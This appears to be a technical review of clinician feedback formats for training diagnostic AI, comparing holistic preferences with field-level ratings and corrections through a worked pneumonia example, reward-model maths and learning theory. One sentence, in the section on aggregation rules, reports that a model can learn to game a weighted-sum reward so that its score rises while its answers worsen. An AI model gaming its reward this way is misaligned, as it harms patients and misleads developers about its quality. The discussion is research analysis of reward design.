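# Field-level corrections and holistic preferences in training diagnostic AI

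## What clinicians are asked to do in each format

A diagnostic AI model takes in patient information, such as symptoms, blood results or an X-ray, and produces an assessment for a doctor to act on. Many of these models are large language models, which learn to predict text from huge collections of documents. Developers then train them further on human judgments of their answers. In medicine, these judgments usually have to come from clinicians, whose time is expensive, so developers must decide what to ask them for.

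That decision matters most when the model produces a structured diagnostic output, which is an answer divided into named fields that can each be right or wrong. A clinician can mark or correct each field, or can pick the better of two complete outputs without giving a reason, which is called a holistic preference. Developers of general chatbots mostly rely on holistic preferences. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and observed that many people now treat "human feedback" and "pairwise preferences" as the same thing, although a choice between two outputs gives a model very limited information. It is unsettled which method produces the better diagnostic model, and no published trial seems to have compared the two with clinicians' time held equal.

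### One patient, two outputs

In this constructed example, a 67-year-old man has had a fever and a cough for four days. His blood oxygen is low, at 91%, and his chest X-ray shows an opacity (a pale patch where healthy lung would look dark) at the base of the right lung. A model produces two outputs, A and B, with the same six fields. A panel of experienced doctors has agreed on the right value for each field.

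| Field | Right value | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Location | Right lower lobe | **Left lower lobe** | Right lower lobe |
| Severity | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Urgency | Hospital assessment today | Hospital assessment today | **Clinic visit within a week** |
| Next test | Blood tests and blood cultures | Blood tests and blood cultures | Blood tests and blood cultures |
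| Follow-up | Repeat chest X-ray in six weeks | Repeat chest X-ray in six weeks | Repeat chest X-ray in six weeks |

Each output has five fields right and one wrong, but the errors would do different harm. The wrong lung in output A probably wouldn't change today's treatment, though it could confuse whoever reads the repeat X-ray. The wrong urgency in output B would leave a man with low oxygen at home for days.

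A clinician who gives a holistic preference reads both outputs and clicks "A is better". Only the click is recorded, so a later reader cannot tell that the clinician chose A because of urgency, or whether they noticed that A names the wrong lung. A colleague who cares more about an accurate medical record might click B, and that reason would not be recorded either.

With field ratings, the same clinician marks each of the six fields in both outputs as right or wrong, for twelve marks in all. The clinician marks every field right except the location in A and the urgency in B. These marks show which fields are wrong but not what the correct values are. This matters for urgency, because "wrong" doesn't show whether the man should come in today or tomorrow, or needs an ambulance now.

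A field correction fills that gap. The clinician changes "left lower lobe" to "right lower lobe" in A and "clinic visit within a week" to "hospital assessment today" in B, and leaves the other fields unchanged. Those unchanged fields are ambiguous because she may have checked them or skipped them. The last format is a full rewrite, in which she sets both drafts aside and writes all six fields herself.

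### Two choices inside one question

Feedback formats differ in whether the clinician judges one field at a time or the whole output, and in whether the clinician gives a verdict or supplies the right value. Metz and colleagues' proposed taxonomy treats the size of what is judged as one dimension and the person's intent, which may be to evaluate or to instruct, as another. Combining the two choices gives four formats.

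| | The clinician gives a verdict | The clinician supplies the right value |
|---|---|---|
| **On the whole output** | Holistic preference: "A is better than B" | Full rewrite: a new answer with all six fields |
| **On one field** | Field rating: "Location: wrong" | Field correction: "Location: right lower lobe" |

Medical projects already use several of these formats, though seldom in pure form. The last stage of training for LLaMA-Clinic, a model that writes clinic notes from recorded conversations between doctors and patients, used holistic preferences. In *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) had physicians label which of the model's own outputs they preferred for 147 such conversations, then used the labels for two rounds of training.

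Doctors are more familiar with correcting parts of an output, because it resembles ordinary supervision. The system in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) interviews a patient and then drafts a note in four sections: what the patient reports, what examination and tests show, the assessment with its possible diagnoses, and the plan. An overseeing physician can edit any section before signing off on a message to the patient, or ask for a follow-up consultation instead. A section is coarser than a field, since the assessment alone may list several diagnoses. Physicians edited the notes to make the advice safe to send.

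In radiology, *FineRadScore* (2024) uses finer units, with line-by-line corrections to chest X-ray reports and a severity score for each correction. In its data, radiologists left most lines unchanged and deleted or rewrote the rest at similar rates. Its error categories include false findings, missed findings, wrong locations and wrong severities, similar to the fields in the pneumonia example.

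A rubric is a list of criteria on which a judge scores an output separately, and these criteria are easily confused with fields. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a platform on which clinicians chose between two blinded answers and also scored each answer from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, with −1 or −2 marking a clinically meaningful failure. An accuracy score applies to the whole answer, so a −1 shows that something in the answer is inaccurate but not where the mistake is. Evidence about rubrics therefore applies only in part to field ratings.

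Many studies change both the unit of feedback and the kind of response clinicians give, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. In a clear example, *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023) recruited 16 radiologists for two tasks on chest X-ray reports, covering 554 cases, with two radiologists evaluating each report. In one task, the radiologist compared two complete reports, one from a model and one from a human colleague, and judged which was more useful without knowing their sources. In the other, the radiologist corrected a single report where needed, giving the reason for each correction and whether the error was clinically significant. The second task differs from the first in three ways: the radiologist responds to individual errors rather than whole reports, supplies the correct text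 rather than a verdict, and sees one report rather than two. If the second task proved more informative, it would be impossible to tell from the design which of these differences was responsible.

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) comes closer to changing one thing at a time. Six licensed mental health clinicians compared pairs of replies to 100 patient questions. For each pair, they chose the better reply on each of six criteria, including safety and empathy, and then overall. All seven choices are between the same two replies, so only the breadth of the judgment varies. The study is not about diagnosis, and its criteria are again qualities of a reply rather than parts of one.

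### From an entry to a trained model

These entries do not change a diagnostic model directly. Developers usually use such feedback to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes in the patient's case and an output and returns a single score, higher for outputs that people would like better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the language model on good examples. They then sample pairs of outputs for the same prompt, ask people which they prefer, and fit the reward model to the choices. Finally, the language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards higher scores. Training also penalizes the language model for moving too far from where it started, because the reward model's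 scores are only accurate for outputs similar to the ones it learned from.

A click on "A is better" is not a number, so something has to connect clicks to scores. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from a picture of a slightly unreliable judge. Each output has a true score r, the judge perceives that score plus some random error, and she picks whichever output looks better to her. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, then

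P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that people's choices are as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference d, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, and Zeng and colleagues note that in general no single reward function fits the choices best. Fixing the score of one reference output removes the ambiguity. A reward model trained only on comparisons can therefore rank A above B for this patient, but its scores have no natural cutoff between acceptable and dangerous outputs.

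Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. Part of its appeal, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, is that reliable reward models are hard to train and a poor one damages everything downstream. Rafailov and colleagues start from the goal of RLHF, a high reward with a penalty for drifting, and show that for any given reward function the ideal language model follows from a formula. Turned around, the formula gives the reward that a language model implies:

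r(output) = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is the same for A and B, so it cancels in the difference used in the Bradley-Terry model, leaving an expression that uses only probabilities the language model can compute. Training then raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of output A and halved that of output B, the implied chance that a clinician prefers A is about 53%.

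Both methods were developed around comparisons, but they can also use the other formats. A reward model can be trained to predict ratings directly. For corrections, *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) describes two options for learning systems in general. Developers can train the model directly on the corrected version, or they can turn the correction into a comparison in which the corrected version is preferred. Applied to text, the second option produces an edit pair, in which the original output A is the rejected answer and output A with "right lower lobe" is the preferred one.

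An advantage of this kind of edit pair is that its two halves differ in a single word. A common shortcut in medical DPO lacks this advantage: to avoid paying experts for preferences, developers use an existing reference answer as the preferred one. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026), which deals with models that read medical images, explains that reference answers tend to be shorter and more structured than the model's own, so the model can learn the style and keep the clinical error. However, *Actionable Feedback* (2026), on clinicians' edits to AI-written documentation, warns against treating every edit as the correct answer.

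### The case for each approach

Supporters of field-level feedback start from credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of an output was good or bad. A correction to the location field identifies that part directly. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about clinicians who accept, modify or reject an AI recommendation. They argue that a modification shows that the new action is better than the old one, that the old one was nearly right, and which way the learner should adjust. The paper presents a framework from a company, Altitude, and they had not yet reported tests of its predictions. They also note that a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought appears to agree with them, a problem that applies to any field left unchanged. Elhassan and colleagues argue for separate criteria for safety reasons,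 because a fluent or confident answer can win a comparison without being the safer one.

One argument for holistic judgment is that people often find it easier to compare two things than to give either an absolute score, and writing a good answer from scratch takes more work still. Another is that a clinician who clicks "A is better" has already weighed the fields against each other for that particular patient. Field ratings need an aggregation rule, a formula that combines the separate scores into one reward, and somebody has to choose it. With equal weights, outputs A and B tie at five out of six. If urgency counts three times as much as any other field, A scores 7/8 and B scores 5/8, and if location gets the triple weight, the scores are reversed. *MedUPS* (2026), a project on uncommon medical cases, uses such a rule. A language model grades each answer on correctness, specificity, grounding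 in the evidence and completeness, and the reward adds the grades with weights of 3, 1, 2 and 1. The developers picked those weights in advance and did not test others, so they do not know how much the trained models depend on them.

Others ask for both kinds of entry because they think detailed scores show where the fault is and an overall choice shows how much it matters. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) divides the helpfulness of a medical answer into six dimensions, including completeness, harmlessness and practicality, because it is hard to tell from a single score which deficiency lowered it. It also uses pairwise comparisons, in which judges grade each preference as slight, moderate or significant. On the pneumonia case, a clinician working this way might correct the lung in A and the urgency in B, then record a significant preference for A.

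## What a reward model can learn from each format

Whatever clinicians enter, a reward model has to turn each output into a single number. The simplest way to do this is a weighted sum. Let x be 1 for a field that is right and 0 for a field that is wrong, and let w be a weight for how much that field matters. With six fields,

r(output) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + w₆x₆.

Computing this reward requires knowing which fields are right and how much weight each one has. Field-level feedback identifies the right fields but doesn't give their weights. Holistic preferences provide some information about the weights, but it is mixed with the effects of everything else that differs between the two outputs. Real reward models are neural networks that take text as input and need not compute a weighted sum, but the sum makes it easy to see what information each format lacks.

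### Where the credit for a click goes

For the 67-year-old man with pneumonia, outputs A and B both have the right diagnosis, severity, next test and follow-up. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels those four terms and leaves two:

d = r(A) − r(B) = w(urgency) − w(location).

The click "A is better" is evidence that d is positive, which would mean urgency matters more than location. It gives no information about the other four weights and doesn't determine the values of these two. Weights of 3 for urgency and 1 for location fit the click, but so do weights of 1 and −1, which would lower the reward for naming the correct lung.

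Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, describe the same limit geometrically. If every possible set of weights is a point in space, each preference defines a flat boundary through the origin and rules out the points on one side. Multiplying all the weights by ten changes no ranking, so such comparisons can determine only the ratios between weights, or five numbers for six fields. Their method generates pairs for the judge so that each answer rules out about half of the remaining possible weights. Clinicians usually see pairs that a model happened to write. If that model always gets the follow-up right, no comparison will constrain the weight on follow-up.

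Training still has to put the credit for a click somewhere. The Bradley-Terry loss for a holistic preference is −log P, where P is the probability that the reward model gives to the clinician's choice. In a weighted sum, each training step changes a weight in proportion to (1 − P) times the difference between the two outputs on that trait. Suppose that A is also better written than B, by one unit on some scale of polish, and that the reward model can detect polish. All weights start at zero, so P starts at 50%, and one step of size one has this effect:

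| Trait | A minus B | Weight after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | +1 | +0.5 |
| Location | −1 | −0.5 |
| Polish | +1 | +0.5 |
| Diagnosis, severity, next test, follow-up | 0 | 0 |

The reward model now gives A a lead of 1.5 points and an 82% chance of winning, which fits the clinician's click well. The clinician chose A for its urgency, but urgency accounts for only a third of the lead and polish for another third. The rest comes from a negative weight on location, so the reward model scores naming the wrong lung above naming the correct one.

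Further clicks can correct this if the traits don't always occur together in the data. A pair that differs only in location would raise the weight on location again, and a well-written output that clinicians reject for its urgency would reduce the credit for polish. If the better output is nearly always longer or more fluent, more clicks of the same kind won't help the model distinguish quality from length or fluency. DPO has the same problem at the level of words. Its reward for an output is the sum of contributions from each word, and the loss depends only on the total, so it doesn't direct credit to "right lower lobe" rather than "the image shows". *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* found that DPO put little of its reward on the medical words in chest X-ray reports.

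A simple remedy is to ask for the reason behind a preference. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) studied robots that learn a person's driving style from comparisons, and also asked which feature was most responsible for each choice. Their formula makes a feature a more likely answer when it has a larger weight and when the two options differ more on it. With a weight of 3 on urgency, 1 on each other field and their consistency setting at 1, the formula gives a clinician comparing A and B a 75% chance of answering "urgency" and a 10% chance of answering "location". The answer gives direct evidence about the size of a weight, in addition to the direction given by the choice between A and B.

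Basu and colleagues simulated drivers with 20 different sets of true weights over seven features and allowed up to 40 questions. The learner recovered the true weights faster when users also named the feature behind their choice, whether the simulated users were perfect or error-prone. The simulation assumes that people know which feature moved them and that this feature is on the list. A clinician swayed by fluent prose might still answer "urgency".

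### What field ratings and corrections leave open

With field ratings, developers can train a separate predictor for each field. The predictor reads the case and the output and returns a probability p that the field is right. Its loss is −log of the probability it gave to the clinician's mark. For output A, training lowers p for location and raises it for the other five fields. A predictor can still learn to rely on polished writing if well-written outputs tend to have the right urgency, but a mark on urgency no longer affects the predictor for location.

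In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), the predictors also give their rewards where the errors occur. One predictor checks each part of a sentence for irrelevance, another checks each sentence for false statements, and each returns +1 or −1 at the end of the segment it checks. A third, trained with a comparison loss, scores the whole answer for completeness. In the pneumonia example, the penalty for the wrong lung would come right after "left lower lobe" instead of at the end of the output. *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the comparison but splits each pair of answers into one training example per criterion and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to each. If this method were applied to fields, the reward model would learn that A wins on urgency and B wins on location.

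None of these losses contains the weights, so a predictor can learn to spot wrong urgency and wrong location perfectly even if nothing in its training data shows which mistake is worse. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that detailed labels are richer because developers can work out a preference from criterion labels, but not the reverse. That holds only once the weights are fixed, as they are in that paper, where they come with the rubric.

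Six right-or-wrong fields can form 64 patterns, which make 2,016 pairs of different patterns. In 665 of those pairs, one output gets every field right that the other does, plus at least one more, so it wins under any positive weights. In the remaining two-thirds, including A against B, the winner depends on the weights. Real errors aren't spread evenly over the patterns, so the share of pairs that depend on the weights could be higher or lower in practice.

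A field correction also shows how far off the model was, but not how much the error harms the patient. Edit pairs built from corrections have the same limit. Output A and its version with "right lower lobe" differ only in location, and the corrected version wins, so the pair shows that the weight on location is positive. Output B and its corrected version show the same for urgency. Neither pair shows that urgency matters more than location.

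For edit pairs, the loss can focus on the words that changed. Ordinary DPO adds up the contributions of every word in an output. The restricted loss has the same form,

loss = −log σ(sum over the new words − sum over the replaced words),

where σ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability in the Bradley-Terry model. In an edit pair, the words before the change cancel even in ordinary DPO, because both the words and everything before them are identical. The words after the change don't cancel. A language model computes each word's probability from the text that precedes it, so "moderate" gets a slightly different probability after "left lower lobe" than after "right lower lobe". The restricted loss leaves out those later words, and only the choice between "left" and "right" earns credit. Because so few words then carry the reward, *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained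 Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* adds a penalty that keeps every word's probability close to the starting model's.

An edit pair isolates one field, so it can't teach a reward model whether an error in that field is worse than an error in another. A holistic preference between two diagnostic outputs, each wrong in a different field, can provide that comparison, though other differences between the outputs can also affect the choice.

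### Where the weights come from

Developers can ask experts to set the weights. Wu and colleagues chose theirs by hand (0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual accuracy and 0.3 for completeness), then tried other values for relevance. Lowering that weight from 0.4 to 0.2 while keeping the feedback the same made the trained model's answers 46% longer on average. Measured with their own predictors, the share of sentences without factual errors rose from 76% to 86%, while the share of segments without irrelevant content fell from about 64% to 43%.

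*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that equal weights let several minor criteria outweigh an essential one. On the pneumonia case, an output with only the urgency wrong scores 5/6 under equal weights, even though it leaves a man with low oxygen at home. An output with the wrong lung and the wrong follow-up scores 4/6. Equal weights also may not have equal effects, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), because judges separate good from bad more widely on some criteria than on others. If a predictor's scores run from 0.4 to 0.6 for urgency and from 0.1 to 0.9 for follow-up, follow-up can move the total four times as much.

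The alternative is to fit the weights to overall judgments. A single click shows only that urgency outweighs location, but many clicks can show by how much. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if 88% of clinicians choose A, the gap between the two weights is two points, and if 62% do, it is half a point. This assumes that the split reflects how close the outputs are, but careless clicks also pull it towards 50%, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Pairs that trade one serious error for several small ones also provide evidence. If clinicians accept a wrong location, severity and follow-up together to avoid a wrong urgency, then urgency must outweigh the other three combined.

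*EcomWriteBench* (2026), a test of writing for online shops, learned its weights from pairwise preferences in this way. One set of weights for all tasks agreed with 85.2% of held-out human preferences, compared with 87.1% for a separate set for each category of task and 89.0% for a separate set for each task. Diagnosis is very different from writing product descriptions, but clinical weights plausibly vary at least as much. Getting the urgency wrong matters more for a man with low oxygen than for someone with a mild rash, and a fixed list of weights doesn't account for that difference.

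*From Structure to Validity* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It kept the criteria and the judgments on them fixed, varied only how the scores were combined, and found no consistent improvement from more elaborate weighting. But its baseline already gave each criterion an importance score from 1 to 5, so the result applies to refining sensible weights, not to omitting them. An average over many tasks could also hide the effect of a rule that matters only in the few cases where an output is dangerous.

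### Sum, learned combination and veto

The table shows the results of three aggregation rules for four outputs on the same patient. The weighted sum gives urgency three times the weight of every other field. The learned combination uses invented weights like those a fit to clinicians' overall judgments might produce: 4 each for diagnosis and urgency, 2 for the next test, 1 for severity, and 0.5 each for location and follow-up. The veto uses the weighted sum but sets the reward to zero if the urgency is wrong.

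| Output | Weighted sum | Learned combination | Safety veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: location wrong | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| B: urgency wrong | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0 |
| C: location, severity and follow-up wrong | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| D: every field wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum gives B and C the same reward, although only B would keep the man out of hospital. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), weighted sums in general have this weakness, because an answer that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost reward on easier ones. A language model can learn to do this systematically during training, so that its reward rises while its answers get worse.

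The learned combination puts C ahead of B because the imagined clinicians cared little about C's errors. It needs field ratings to find the errors and overall judgments to determine how much they matter. Collins, Kim and colleagues built a two-stage reward model of this kind for images in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024). *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes a related option that replaces the formula with a language model, which reads the whole list of criteria, with labels for their importance, and returns one overall score. Developers then don't have to tune the weights, but the weighing happens inside another model, where it is harder to inspect than a list of six numbers.

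Only the veto guarantees that good work on other fields can't make up for a dangerous urgency rating. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a veto that sets the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria are only partly met. The drawback is that B and D in the table both receive zero, so a model that improves from D to B gains no reward for fixing five of the six fields.

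Softer rules avoid this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes grouping criteria that must all hold and rewarding them only when all are met. If diagnosis, urgency and next test form such a group, B drops from 0.63 to 0.38, below C but still above D. Geng and colleagues compare safety violations first and other qualities only in a tie, which would also keep B above D if B and D each counted as one violation.

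### When one field changes the value of another

All the rules so far give credit for each correct field on its own, but diagnostic fields often depend on each other. Suppose developers add a seventh field, treatment, for which the correct value is antibiotics. Output E mistakes the pneumonia for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and recommends a blood thinner. Output F makes the same wrong diagnosis but recommends antibiotics. F scores higher on the fields because its treatment is correct, but it is incoherent, since antibiotics don't treat a clot. E is wrong in both fields, but a doctor can follow its logic and discard the whole plan once a scan rules out the clot.

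Whether E or F is better depends on who acts on the output. If nobody checks it, F is better for this patient, because he gets the drug he needs and avoids an unnecessary risk of bleeding. If a doctor reviews it first, E may be better because its mistake is easier to trace, although its coherence can also make the mistake more persuasive. A holistic preference would record the clinician's judgment in either case, while a sum of field scores always ranks F first.

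The next test gives a clearer case against the weighted sum. When the diagnosis is right, blood cultures are a better next step than a CT scan for clots. When the output wrongly names an embolism, the scan is arguably better, because it would show that there is no clot and would probably show the pneumonia. In a weighted sum, the right test adds the same amount whatever the diagnosis. No single weight can rank both pairs of outputs correctly, because it would have to be positive for the first pair and negative for the second.

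A weighted sum misranks outputs for several reasons, and better weights fix only some of them. Refitting can correct wrong weights, and fitting separate weights for each type of case can handle weights that vary between patients. But a sum with any fixed weights fails when a field's value changes sign depending on another field, and it can also fail when clinicians apply thresholds. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, cite interviews about who should receive a donated kidney, in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum can't express.

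An interaction term is the obvious repair. It adds a reward that depends on two fields together:

r = 1 × (diagnosis right) − 0.5 × (test right) + 1.5 × (both right).

An output scores 2 if both fields are right, 1 if only the diagnosis is right, 0 if both are wrong, and −0.5 if only the test is right. When the diagnosis is an embolism, the CT scan now ranks above the blood cultures, as the clinician wanted. But an output that diagnoses an embolism and orders a knee X-ray also scores 0, because both fields are wrong. Right/wrong marks are the same for a coherent error and an absurd one, so no formula based only on those marks can reward coherence. The developers would need the fields' actual values, which the output text preserves, or a separate rating of whether the fields fit together.

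Another difficulty is the number of terms, since six fields allow 57 interactions among two or more of them. A model with all 57 could reproduce any ranking of the 64 patterns, but only by holding a separate score for each pattern, and clinicians would have to supply enough comparisons to fit those scores. Models with fewer terms aren't guaranteed to reproduce every ranking. Kitch and Shah prove that for some preferences, several common models, including additive models with interactions, predict overall scores as badly as random guessing, up to a constant factor. Their proof concerns worst cases and doesn't show how common such preferences are among clinicians.

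Their own method assumes only that improving one criterion never lowers the overall score, and it penalises departures from a weighted sum unless the data support them. On hotel ratings, it cut the estimated avoidable error by up to 69% relative to a linear model, but the gain was small compared with the noise in the ratings. The method wouldn't work for the embolism example, where replacing a wrong test with the right one makes the output worse.

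Another approach lets developers state which fields depend on which. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, deal with criteria that earn credit although something they rely on has failed. Their method, GEAR, draws links from prerequisites to the criteria that need them, and discounts a criterion when its prerequisite looks unmet. For a strong link with a single prerequisite, the adjusted score is

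score × (q + 0.2 × (1 − q)),

where q is the estimated probability that the prerequisite holds. If a judge gives F's diagnosis a 10% chance of being right and its treatment a score of 0.9, the treatment's credit falls from 0.9 to 0.25. A hard gate would cut it to zero.

Lv and colleagues compared the three rules by training language models with each. On HealthBench, a test of medical dialogue, one of the two models scored 56.7 with a plain weighted sum, 54.6 with hard gating and 62.9 with GEAR, and the order was the same for the other model. They describe hard gates as brittle when the judge's scores are noisy, because one mistaken zero also removes credit that the answer deserved. Safety vetoes carry the same risk, since a reward model that often misjudges urgency would often give good outputs no reward. The criteria in this experiment describe whole answers rather than diagnostic fields,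 so the size of the gain may differ for fields. GEAR also doesn't settle the dispute between E and F, because it can only reduce credit, which shrinks F's lead but never puts E ahead.

The last source of misranking is a consideration that no field covers, such as whether the man lives alone. The accuracy of Collins and colleagues' reward model dropped sharply when the attributes they had collected left out the ones that determined the overall score. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) partly addressed this problem in a driving simulation, described in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*. They kept the hand-chosen features and had a small neural network learn another from people's comparisons, which improved predictions of those people's preferences. A diagnostic reward model could similarly combine field scores for the known errors with a term learned from whole outputs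 for the rest. That term could capture the coherence of E or the needs of a man who lives alone, but it could just as easily reward polish.

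## Theory: how much a correction or a comparison tells the learner

Feedback formats differ in how much information an entry can contain, as well as in what the information is about. Information theory measures the amount in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers were equally likely, and an answer that everybody expected is worth less. If the chance of "yes" is p, the answer is worth on average

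H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

a quantity known as entropy.

### Counting the bits

A choice between outputs A and B has two possible results, so it gives the learner at most 1 bit of information on average. It gives the full bit only if both outputs were equally likely to win. If A comes from a stronger model that wins 90% of the time, the choice gives H(0.1), or about 0.47 bits.

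Now suppose that a clinician marks the six fields of one output as right or wrong. Each field is wrong 10% of the time, and errors in different fields are independent. The marks are worth

6 × 0.469 = 2.81 bits.

A field correction adds the right value. If each field has eight possible values, a wrong one leaves seven, and a choice among seven equally likely values is worth log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. The clinician makes that choice for only one field in ten, so it adds 0.281 bits per field on average:

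6 × (0.469 + 0.281) = 4.50 bits.

These totals shrink quickly as the model improves.

| Share of fields wrong | Six right/wrong marks | Six marks plus right values | Pairs with no error in either output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.81 bits | 4.50 bits | 28% |
| 5% | 1.72 bits | 2.56 bits | 54% |
| 2% | 0.85 bits | 1.19 bits | 78% |

Once fewer than about 2.5% of fields are wrong, six marks carry less than 1 bit in total, because almost every mark will be "right". Rare errors also make comparisons less useful. The last column, which assumes that the two outputs err independently, covers pairs in which a clinician can choose only on style or at random. Her choice may still count as a full bit under the formula, as a coin toss would, because entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is, regardless of whether it relates to the patient.

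Marks give less information when errors in different fields are correlated. Suppose the next test is wrong in 70% of the outputs with a wrong diagnosis, but still wrong in 10% of outputs overall. After the clinician has marked the diagnosis, her mark on the next test gives 0.28 bits instead of 0.47. If all six fields are always right or wrong together, the six marks give 0.47 bits in total, less than half the maximum for a single preference.

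The bits also carry different information, since marks concern single fields and comparisons concern the ranking of whole outputs. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the standard lower bound on the number of clicks needed to learn a full ranking. K outputs have K! possible rankings, and each click at best halves the number still possible, so a learner needs at least log₂(K!) clicks. For the 64 possible patterns of right and wrong fields, that is 296 clicks, unless the learner assumes something that rules out most rankings, such as that an output's score is a weighted sum over its fields.

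Asking for the best of three outputs raises the maximum information per answer to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that best-of-three choices, unlike choices between two options, can also identify correlations in people's preferences, such as a tendency for those who like one output to like another.

### Accepting an output or fixing one field

The count for corrections assumes that the clinician checks all six fields. A busy one may fix the worst mistake and move on. Dasgupta and Luby (2017), in *Learning from partial correction*, analysed this kind of feedback. Their learner chooses among a finite set of hypotheses, where each hypothesis is a complete rule for turning cases into outputs. Each step runs as follows:

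1. The learner picks a hypothesis that agrees with all the feedback so far.
2. A case arrives at random, and the learner shows the expert its output, which has c components.
3. If every component is right, the expert accepts the output. Otherwise she picks one wrong component and supplies its right value.

An acceptance therefore confirms all c components, while a correction gives the right value of one and says nothing about the others.

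The main guarantee limits how long learning can take. Let |H| be the number of hypotheses, ε the share of outputs that may contain an error, and δ the tolerated chance of failure. Whichever errors the expert chooses to fix, the learner reaches a good enough hypothesis within a number of steps proportional to

(c / ε) × log(|H| / δ).

With six fields, a million hypotheses, ε of 10% and δ of 5%, the constants from their proof give a limit of about 4,000 outputs. They also construct problems that need nearly as many steps as the formula allows, so a better proof couldn't lower the limit much in general. Their learner may change its hypothesis after every output, which would be impractical for a large model. A variant that keeps each hypothesis for a fixed batch of outputs is closer to how developers retrain models. In the same example, this variant needs at most about 8,100 outputs and 24 hypotheses.

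The guarantee holds only if one of the hypotheses is exactly right, the expert never errs, and the learner stays consistent with every past correction. But clinicians disagree about some fields, and a neural network trained on a correction can still repeat the mistake. The figure of 4,000 therefore illustrates how the bound scales but doesn't predict how many corrections a diagnostic model would need.

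The proof was difficult because the expert chooses which field to correct, which makes the data non-random. Standard results about learning assume that the labelled examples are a random sample of the cases on which the model will be tested. Here, which field gets a label depends on what the current model gets wrong and which error the expert notices. Obvious errors are overrepresented, and a field that the model often gets slightly wrong may go uncorrected for a long time.

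Suppose a model has to learn the blood oxygen level below which a patient needs assessment today. The right cutoff is 94%, but the model uses 85%, so it rates six patients with levels of 86, 88, 89, 91, 92 and 93% as able to wait. If a doctor may correct only one rating, she will naturally pick the patient at 86%, who is in the most danger. That correction shows only that the cutoff is above 86%, so it doesn't settle whether the other five patients need assessment today. Correcting the rating for the patient at 93% would have settled all six, because anyone with less oxygen needs assessment at least as soon.

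In an abstract version of this problem, Dasgupta and Luby find that the expert's choices can speed up or slow down learning by a factor of up to c, the number of items on a screen. Fixing the biggest mistake is the least informative policy in their example. In one case, where the same screen keeps coming back, that policy needs c/2 rounds to halve the error, while labels on randomly chosen items would need only a few rounds, however large c is.

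The guarantee holds even if the expert is hostile, because the learner never repeats an error she has corrected. Once she has corrected the obvious mistakes, only subtler ones remain, so her feedback must eventually cover every part of the problem where the learner still errs.

### What an untouched field means

When a clinician leaves a field unchanged, she may have checked it and found it correct, skipped it, or seen an error that she thought too minor to fix. Under Dasgupta and Luby's protocol, the learner draws no conclusion from an unchanged field, since the expert could make only one fix. Many real systems treat unchanged fields as correct.

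The difference matters even when clinicians are fairly careful. Suppose that the model gets 10% of locations wrong and that the clinician overlooks 30% of those errors. Among the locations she leaves untouched,

0.03 / (0.03 + 0.90) = 3.2%

are wrong. That seems a tolerable error rate for training data, but these labels are the model's own mistakes. Treating untouched fields as correct would train the model to repeat 30% of its location errors. If she never reads the location at all, the untouched fields are wrong 10% of the time, exactly as before she opened the case.

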